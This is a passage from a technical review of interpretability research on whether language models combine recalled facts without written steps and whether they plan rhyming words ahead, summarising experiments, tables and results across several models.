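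Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the composition experiment with chains that mixed familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model eventually learned to answer when the unfamiliar fact was in the first hop, but never when it was in the second. The researchers argue that the upper layers had not been trained to look such facts up. When the model trains on a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output in a nearly linear way. To test this explanation, the researchers trained just the upper layers on the unfamiliar facts, using activations as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on unfamiliar second hops improved substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop examples.

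Another solution is to use the same parameters for the lower and upper halves of the model, so that both hops can use a single copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues found that this let the model combine unfamiliar facts, though it took much longer to learn this than to combine familiar ones. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a GPT-style model reached 97% when only the second hop was unfamiliar and 84% when both were. With facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language, it reached 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

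Grokking itself may not build the circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models with shared parameters followed the same path on familiar facts whether or not they had grokked. On this view, long training extends an existing path to more facts. Wang and colleagues saw the second hop grow stronger during grokking, but in a model without shared parameters, so both findings may be right.

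### Longer chains and larger models

The order of bridge entity first and answer second may not hold for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was first readable at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6.

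One proposal is that the early layers recall many associated facts at once and later layers pick out the relevant one. In GPT-J-6B, an older model, disturbing the early activations at the end of the prompt did more damage than disturbing those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B it did much less damage, so the early signal seems to matter more in GPT-J-6B, the weaker model. An answer that is readable so early could also be a guess based on the question's wording. These results are a reason not to assume that a model works through four hops in order, but they do not undermine the two-hop findings.

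In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied how the bridge entity reaches the answer in two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They searched for attention heads that mattered when the model had to work out the bridge entity, but not when the question named it. Disabling these heads by replacing their outputs with averages increased the loss on the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

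Part of that gap is expected, because the researchers had already dropped any head whose removal did not hurt the answer. They also got almost the same ranking when they used importance on two-hop questions alone, so some of these heads may help with answering in general.

The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in Korean, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and amplified the attention heads common to all five languages. This corrected up to 51.7% of the failures without training or a second pass through the layers. In those cases, the first hop apparently finished early enough, since the remaining layers could still find the answer once the signal was stronger. However, the model could already combine the same facts in English, so its failures on questions it gets wrong in every language may have a different cause.

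## How reliably models combine facts without writing them down

Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representations, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that a model can combine two facts in a single forward pass. To find out how often models do this, researchers have to ask many two-hop questions and count only the correct answers that are unlikely to come from a shortcut.

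### Ruling out easier routes to the answer

A model could correctly answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" without working out the year. The bridge entity is 1984, when the Games took place in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, so many documents mention her alongside the United States, which is also a sensible guess for any question about an Olympic host.

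In November 2024, researchers released a test set designed to exclude such routes. They dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as questions that a model could answer by guessing or from part of the wording. They also scored each model only on questions where it knew both facts separately:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{questions with both facts and the combined answer right}}{\text{questions with both facts right}}$$

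The best models of the time scored about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The bridge entity could also be read from the activations more often for question types that models answered well. One possible reason for the gap is that ordinary text often uses a country as the starting point for another fact, such as its capital, currency or anthem, but seldom uses a year that way.

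Those scores are two years old and no longer describe the leading models. The gap between countries and years still matters for interpreting newer results, because it makes a model's average depend heavily on which kinds of question the test includes.

Even after filtering, outsiders cannot be sure that a subject and an answer never appeared together in the training data of leading models, because the developers do not publish that data. Using invented facts avoids this problem.

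### Teaching a model fictional facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned models on facts about made-up characters. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. Because the facts are invented, a model could score above chance only by using what it learned in the experiment.

The researchers made 693 such chains. To teach the models to combine facts silently, they included 450 of the chains in the training data in full, with the two single facts and the two-hop question answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, they included only the single facts and then tested the models on the two-hop questions. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

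Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts. They could also combine them when they wrote out the steps, although GPT-4o did this less well than GPT-4o-mini. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. For the two open models, the researchers compared the loss on the right city with the loss on a city picked at random from the other answers. The two losses were almost identical throughout training, so the models did not rate the right city as noticeably more likely than a random one.

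The name "two-hop curse" alludes to the reversal curse, an earlier finding that models may learn a fact in only one direction. For example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. Balesni and colleagues suspected that models' difficulty with silent two-hop reasoning was a similarly basic limitation. They thought this could make AI agents easier to oversee, since an agent would have to plan in writing.

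The models did better when the two facts appeared together. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored above zero when both facts about a character were in the same training document. It also did so without fine-tuning when the two facts were in the prompt, shuffled among facts from ten other chains. However, the result with shared documents is weak evidence that the model combines facts, because if "Russ" always comes shortly before "Showing" in training, the model can learn to link them directly. When the facts are in the prompt, the model has to connect them but doesn't have to recall them.

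The researchers also tried two fixes on the models that had learned the facts separately. In one, they trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, so that each would be available when needed. In the other, they added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its middle layers. Neither fix helped. The added term fell to zero on the training questions, but the models did not learn to represent the bridge entity for new characters.

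Bai and colleagues had fixed a model's failure at multiplication with a similar extra term. It may have worked there because a column total follows from the digits by a rule that holds for every problem, whereas nothing about Russ implies that his spouse is Hay. A model can satisfy the extra term by memorizing the spouses in the training questions, which doesn't help it answer questions about other people.

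Balesni and colleagues tested nine models from the Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT families on questions about real facts, collected by Biran and colleagues. They counted a question only if the model knew each fact it had to combine. The models failed completely in more than half of the question categories when they answered without written steps, but had at least some success in most categories when they wrote the steps out. The researchers suggested that the models succeeded without written steps when the facts had appeared together in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

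### Why "curse" was too strong

The revised version of the paper dropped "curse" from its title because a further experiment showed that models can combine facts they learned separately. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the first fact of each pair, which was fictional but involved something real. For example, one fact was that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a made-up person. The question is then who created Nadia's favourite language. The model could know from pretraining who created Scala, but no earlier document could have linked that person to a made-up name.

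They built 17 small datasets of this kind, each with about 20 fictional facts, and asked 63 types of two-hop question. The model recalled more than 99% of the fictional facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, clearly above chance. Because it did not know the other real facts, it would have scored only about 65% even if it had combined facts perfectly, so it answered roughly a third of the questions it had the facts for.

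This shows that a language model can do latent two-hop reasoning, but 20% is far from reliable. It also leaves the earlier failure unexplained. The researchers had suggested that a model represents Hay differently as the answer to a question than as the subject of one, so the result of the first lookup can't serve as input to the second. But the same mismatch should have prevented the model from getting from Nadia Hassan-Virtanen through Scala to its creator.

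A better explanation is that the model needs a second copy of each fact. Zhang and colleagues' small networks could use an unfamiliar fact as the first hop but never as the second, because their upper layers had not learned to look it up. Pretraining text mentions Scala in many contexts, so a model's upper layers may well contain facts about it. Fine-tuning then only has to add the link from Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Scala, which the lower layers can hold. For Russ and Hay, nothing in training required the upper layers to store where Hay was born. Combining a real first fact with a fictional second one would test this explanation, but the experiment only combined a fictional first fact with a real second one.

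Measurements of storage capacity support the same conclusion. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compared how much knowledge models can hold with how well they answer two-hop questions. The results were consistent with a model having to learn each fact twice to answer a two-hop question directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. Some very small models got stuck memorizing the two-hop answers one by one, even though combining the facts would have given them better scores.

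### What the model has to see in pretraining

Fine-tuning adds facts after pretraining, so the failures might have come from adding them too late. To test this, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question is when someone's friend was born.

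The researchers divided the people into two groups, keeping friends and enemies in the same group. Pretraining included single facts about everyone, but two-hop text about only one group. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of that group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other group.

The two-hop text varied in two ways. It either named the bridge entity, as in "Zinedine's friend Thierry was born in August", or left it out, as in "Zinedine's friend was born in August". It was also written either as ordinary sentences or in a database format that lists a subject, a relation and an object. The scores below are for GPT-2 Small on two-hop questions.

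| Two-hop text in pretraining | People who appeared in such text | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge entity | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Database format without the bridge entity | 71% | 1% |
| Database format with the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% |

Without any two-hop text, the model recalled 97% of the single facts but almost never combined them. Text that named the bridge entity did not help on its own, even though it showed exactly how the facts fit together. The model seems to have needed examples that combined facts without naming the bridge entity, as it later had to do itself.

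Karmim and colleagues suggest that adding text with the bridge entity helps once the other kind of text is present, but the evidence is inconsistent. With ordinary sentences, adding it raised GPT-2's score from 54% to 68% but lowered the score of a Llama-style model of similar size from 69% to 58%.

Missing facts only partly explain the other group's failure. In some runs, training on the two-hop text made GPT-2 forget many of the single facts about that group. But after training on the database format without bridge entities, the Llama-style model still got 99% of those facts right, yet only 1% of the two-hop questions. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone.

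The researchers conclude that a model must have seen people in two-hop contexts during pretraining before it can combine facts about them, but this is too strong as a general rule. Llama 3 8B Instruct had never seen Nadia Hassan-Virtanen in a two-hop context, yet it could sometimes get to Scala's creator. The bridge entity in that case was familiar, whereas the friends in the untrained group were not, because no text had used a fact about them as the second hop. The experiments are compatible if exposure matters mainly for the second fact. Larger models may also need less exposure, since the researchers' own models had at most 774 million parameters.

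Even combining facts in the prompt may require a lot of training. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more and gave them a simple two-hop task. Three statements each give one person's birth year, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asks for a birth year. Random guessing among the three years would score 33%.

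The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%. The other models did no better than guessing, although some matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of the transformers' advantage. Size alone cannot explain the failure, because Llama 3 8B Instruct is about the same size and had some success with shuffled facts in the prompt. It had also been trained on far more text and taught to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, because the skill may be hard to add later.

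### Each extra hop needs more data

Three- and four-hop questions are even harder to learn from examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on an invented world with 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data contained every individual fact and a random sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions used new combinations of the same facts.

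The people formed five levels of 100, and every relation led from someone on one level to someone on the next. All questions started at the bottom level, so there were 100 × 20<sup>2</sup> = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplied the number by 20.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions | Enough with a gradual increase in hops |
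|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100,000 |

"Enough" means the model got more than 80% of the test questions right. For three and four hops, the table gives the smallest number of questions that worked among those tried. For two hops, the researchers tried only 20,000, so fewer might also have worked.

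The model's score jumped from 6% with a million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. A researcher who had stopped at a million could easily have concluded that the architecture could not handle four hops.

The amount of data the model needed grew tenfold with each hop, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold. It therefore needed examples of a shrinking share of the possible questions, which suggests that it was learning something general. But the absolute numbers are discouraging, since ordinary text is unlikely to contain millions of four-hop questions about the same 500 people.

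The number of possible relation combinations seems to drive this growth more than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, GPT-2 learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions. This version had only 400 combinations of relations, the same number as the original two-hop task.

In the successful four-hop model, probes could read all three bridge entities and the answer at the last position of the prompt. The researchers also patched that position with activations from questions that differed in only one entity in the chain. Changing the first entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones mattered in higher layers. This model therefore worked through the hops in order, unlike the networks that combined counter inputs in parallel.

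A model that works this way needs more layers for longer chains. The researchers also proved a lower bound on the number of layers *L* for *k* hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

Here *p* is the number of bits in each stored number, *d* is the length of the activation vectors, and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question is about, and it concerns the worst possible set of relations.

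In practice, the bound is very loose. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, which at 16-bit precision makes the denominator about 1.2 million, so the theorem would not rule out a single layer following a chain of a million hops. The evidence that depth limits real models comes from experiments, not from this proof.

Introducing the hops gradually cut the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000, not counting the easier questions. The model trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on two-, three- and four-hop questions. The circuits for the early hops formed in the first stage, and later stages built on them. Mixing the same questions from the start helped much less. A fixed mixture had been enough in Tsilivis and colleagues' work on running totals, so the value of a gradual order seems to depend on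 the task.

Even with the gradual schedule, going from three hops to four required 2.5 times as many questions of the target length. Pretrained GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters, the largest size tested, had the same general problem.

### Frontier models in 2026

The large models released since late 2025 do much better than these small networks would suggest. In January 2026, Greenblatt published results on questions like the one about Tesla's age and the element radon. Such questions link facts from unrelated subjects, often through a number. A biography of Tesla is unlikely to mention radon, so the two probably didn't appear together often in the training data. Guessing that Tesla died between the ages of 60 and 90 and picking one of the corresponding elements would give the right answer only about 3% of the time.

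With extra text after the question, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, its best results. The three-hop score is close to 60% of 60%, as if each extra link reduced the share of correct answers by about the same proportion. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a three-hop score of 18% without extra text and 34% with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

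Greenblatt also found that repeating the question several times helped in much the same way. In the Tesla question, the word "element" comes before the name, so the model first processes "element" without any information about whose age matters. In a second copy of the question, the model can use the whole first copy when processing each word. But repetition doesn't add layers, so the model still has to compute the 86 in an early enough layer to leave room for the second lookup.

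Open models can also answer some two-hop questions immediately. Brauer and colleagues asked models for the last letter of a name they first had to recall, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. With no extra text after the question, DeepSeek V3 got 61% right, Kimi K2 got 69%, and Qwen 3 480B got 43%. These scores probably include more lucky guesses than Greenblatt's, because a few letters are much more common than others at the end of a name.

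The number of hops predicts difficulty poorly. When asked to add the atomic numbers of two elements, DeepSeek V3 scored only 21% and Kimi K2 scored 27%. A model can look up both numbers at once, as with the two ages in a comparison question, leaving only a small addition. Yet both models did much worse on this than on looking up a name and then finding its last letter.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved by a larger margin. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), it correctly answered all 1,000 questions in an n-hop lookup test, including chains of ten links. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The API reported no hidden reasoning tokens. But the post groups the test with abstract reasoning and gives no sample questions, so it is unclear whether the prompt supplies the links. If it does, the result is weak evidence of how well Astra recalls facts, and doesn't show that it could manage ten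 hops on questions like Greenblatt's.

A smaller experiment from September 2026 does involve recalled facts. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on 24 handwritten prompts. One series of prompts asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after. The longer versions replace Belgrade with the last national capital the Danube flows through, then the Danube with the longest river that flows through Ulm, and finally Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

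| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when the question mentioned Einstein instead of Ulm. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop. The extra link at the start of an already long chain probably caused most of it. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance.

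Each percentage comes from asking the same question many times, so it measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how many questions of that length it could answer. Lucky guesses are also more likely than in Greenblatt's test, because most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves about six plausible elements. Astra's 20% on the longest version is little better than guessing among them, and even Sol's 30% on the shortest may be partly luck.

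The prompts' author called the comparison unsystematic and the questions unrealistic, and thought Astra might skip some of the intended steps. The table shows one of the more instructive series. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, with 540 samples per model. Many of the questions were newly written, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. The author estimated Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Both models scored zero when they had to decode a short message from a single example of the cipher.

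Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so it may get several chances to look up a fact. That would help when the first hop is completed late, which made earlier models fail. The comparison with Sol cannot show how much of the improvement comes from looping, because the two models also differ in other ways.

The best current models can usually combine two well-known facts from memory, and Astra can sometimes combine several more. But rivers, capitals and chemical elements appear in huge numbers of documents, often as the second link in a chain. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can't rely on such repetition. The model might learn who manages each project and where each manager works, but be unable to answer immediately when asked where a project's manager works. Testing Astra on characters like Russ and Hay would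 show whether it has improved at combining facts in general or mainly at combining facts that appear often in its training data.

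## Planning ahead in rhyming verse

Two-hop questions test what a model can work out before giving one short answer. In a longer text, a model might also settle on a word well before writing it and choose the words in between to lead up to it. Rhyming couplets are convenient for studying this because the first line restricts how the second can end but leaves the rest of the second line fairly open.

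Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have improvised, writing six sensible words and then finding a rhyme that fit them, or it may have planned, with a representation of "rabbit" already active before the line began and helping to produce "like a starving". The couplet would read the same either way, so telling the two apart requires examining the model's activations.

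### What counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word.

Backward planning requires that a model's representation of a future word affect the words it writes before it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between. Reading a future word with a probe is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model always continues 0,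 2, 4, 6 in the same way, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a test for single features. Let *d<sub>f</sub>* be the direction that feature *f* adds to the activations, *y<sub>n</sub>* the next token, and *y<sub>m</sub>* a later one. The feature counts as planning for *y<sub>m</sub>* if it meets two criteria:

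- **Future-token encoding:** *y<sub>m</sub>* is among the *K* tokens that *d<sub>f</sub>* promotes most.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting *αd<sub>f</sub>* at an early position changes *y<sub>n</sub>*, changes at least one token between *y<sub>n</sub>* and *y<sub>m</sub>*, and removes *y<sub>m</sub>* from the output.

If a feature affects *y<sub>m</sub>* only at the position just before it, they call that improvisation. This test is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect. The words in between must change, but they need not have been leading up to *y<sub>m</sub>*, so an intervention that merely sends the text in another direction could pass, though the researchers excluded cases where the output turned into nonsense.

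### Why next-token training can reward preparation

Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, so it isn't obvious why they would prepare for words further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why activations at earlier tokens are useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict a later one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of it also happens to be useful later.

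Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions draw on earlier activations through attention. Let *θ<sub>i</sub>* be the model's parameters as used at position *i* (they have the same values at every position), and let *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* be the loss on the prediction at position *j*. The gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

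The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second rewards computation at position *i* that lowers the loss at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the second sum and compared them with ordinary models. A larger performance gap between the two means the ordinary models gain more from pre-caching.

The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The model reads a random number *x* at each position. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but at some positions it must give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but the sum is easy if it has already stored each sine as the number came in. With ordinary training, the network stored the sines and made almost no errors, while with myopic training it did little better than always answering zero. The ordinary network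 stored the sines even when only 1% of positions required a sum and about 90% of the stored values were never needed.

On real text the gap was small. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions reached only 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context without rewarding preparation for later tokens. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation in small models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. These models had ordinary pretraining before myopic training, so part of the larger models' gap may come from the difficulty of undoing that pretraining.

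Pre-caching is weaker than planning. The stored sines help with a later answer, but they do not represent that answer, and no output in between depends on them. Training rewards planning only when an early word in the text depends on a later one, as often happens in verse. A poet who ends a line with "like a starving rabbit" may well have chosen "rabbit" first, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict "like" more accurately.

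Hanna and Ameisen suspect that pretraining rewards planning only weakly. The model always continues from the real text, so if it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" as its next input. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may reward planning more strongly.

### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had promoted it. Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" promoted features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped produce the last word of the second line.

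The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme itself, since "like a starving" would not suit "habit". They also traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The evidence for this couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

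In another test, they suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" found in a different poem. They tried this at one position after another, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without injection the model's second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". Other lines were more forced, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a verse about a bot. One of the published lines for "rabbit" ended in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal and not just the word.

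The 70% figure measures how often a strong intervention could impose an ending, even one that broke the rhyme, not how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed some features or the model does not always plan. Jacopin (2026) adds in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the study gives no numerical steering strengths, and since Haiku is a closed model, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

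### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing". To steer from one sound to another, they compared the average activations at the end of the lines for each sound, $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, and added

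$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

at a single position. This was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

Steering at the last word redirected the rhyme in every model. All but two of the models, both among the weakest at rhyming, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

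The result at the last word is weak evidence of forward planning, though Maar and colleagues count both results as evidence. Steering there may only change the sound the model has to rhyme with, much as a different first line would. A model that improvised, attending to the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would also end on the new sound. The result at the line break is stronger evidence. That position contains no word to rhyme with, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line.

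*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes did much better at the line break than at the first word after it. On general text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

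They then used activation patching. In one example, they copied an activation from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" into the same prompt with "fright" in place of "fear", and the model finished the second line with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the copied rhyme replaced the original when they copied the activations at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
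|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts. Even so, Gemma 3 27B clearly differs from the rest. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activation at the line break, but changing that activation had almost no effect.

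In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the layers. Copying a single layer's activations at the last word worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, just as copying at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these heads attend almost exclusively to the last word when processing the line break. Replacing only what the five heads had carried over from that word produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines.

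These heads may only copy the rhyme sound to a new position, whereas Haiku seemed to choose a particular word, "rabbit". Gemma 3 27B can also rhyme without this copy. Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, and did badly only when both were.

Jacopin looked for planning at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using features from openly available tools. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, injecting a feature at the last position raised the probability of the new word to 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting it at any earlier line break had no effect, whereas in Haiku the line break had been the only position that worked.

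When the prompt stops just before the rhyme, however, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore also stopped the prompt at the line break, so that the model had to write the whole line. Injecting "around" there made Gemma 2 2B start 703 of 720 lines with that word, but did not change the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends on the rhyme the poem required.

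Jacopin had chosen features for the words they promote, so he may have missed the features that represent a plan. Patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing features. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the word just before it. Copying the line break's activations at every layer from the first poem to the second produced the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

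The current version of Jacopin's paper says only that the experiments on these small models did not recover a plan at the line break. An earlier version drew the simplest conclusion, that the models choose the rhyme only when they write it. The more cautious wording is right because the patching experiment left the last word of the previous line untouched, and Maar and colleagues had found that steering at that word worked in models from 1 billion parameters up.

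### The words leading up to the rhyme

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues checked whether the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the rest. If "enduring every" leads towards an "-ick" word, the model should produce one more often than chance, even without "brick" in the prompt.

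All the models beat chance on this test. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhyme. Steering the example above from "-ick" to "-ain" changed the favoured ending to "sun and rain", in which "sun and" makes "rain" more likely. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering at the last word and steering at the line break gave similar results. Of the open models tested, these two come closest to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

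Most of this preparation seems to happen late in the second line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only near its end. At the four points the researchers examined, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that the 14B model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time.

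Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but these changes did not make the new rhyme noticeably more likely. The researchers took lines written with and without steering, removed the last word, and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it replaced that word. It was about equally likely to produce the rhyme in both cases. This fits their trace of an ordinary couplet, in which the model shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

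Maar and colleagues' test can detect a much weaker effect than Hanna and Ameisen's. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering continues while the model chooses the last word, so its direct effect on that choice may hide any influence from the preceding words. In Maar and colleagues' test, only the preceding words can influence the choice. But any one rhyme sound is rare, so even a weak effect would beat chance. Both results are consistent with a model that plans only the last few words of a line.

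Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence of such short plans. In Qwen3 14B, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer models in simple children's stories, the larger models wrote whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only a small minority of couplets involved these features, and the effect depended heavily on steering strength.

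Nainani and colleagues tried the carrot couplet on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both their criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word. Other features responded to sounds such as "et" or to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the researchers think these features combined at the last moment to produce "habit".

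This need not conflict with the positive results for other small models. Nainani and colleagues looked for an early representation of a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues steered towards a sound that many words share. A model could pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail the other if the sound was available throughout the line and influenced the last few words, but the model chose between "rabbit" and "habit" only at the end.

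### Articles, verbs and code

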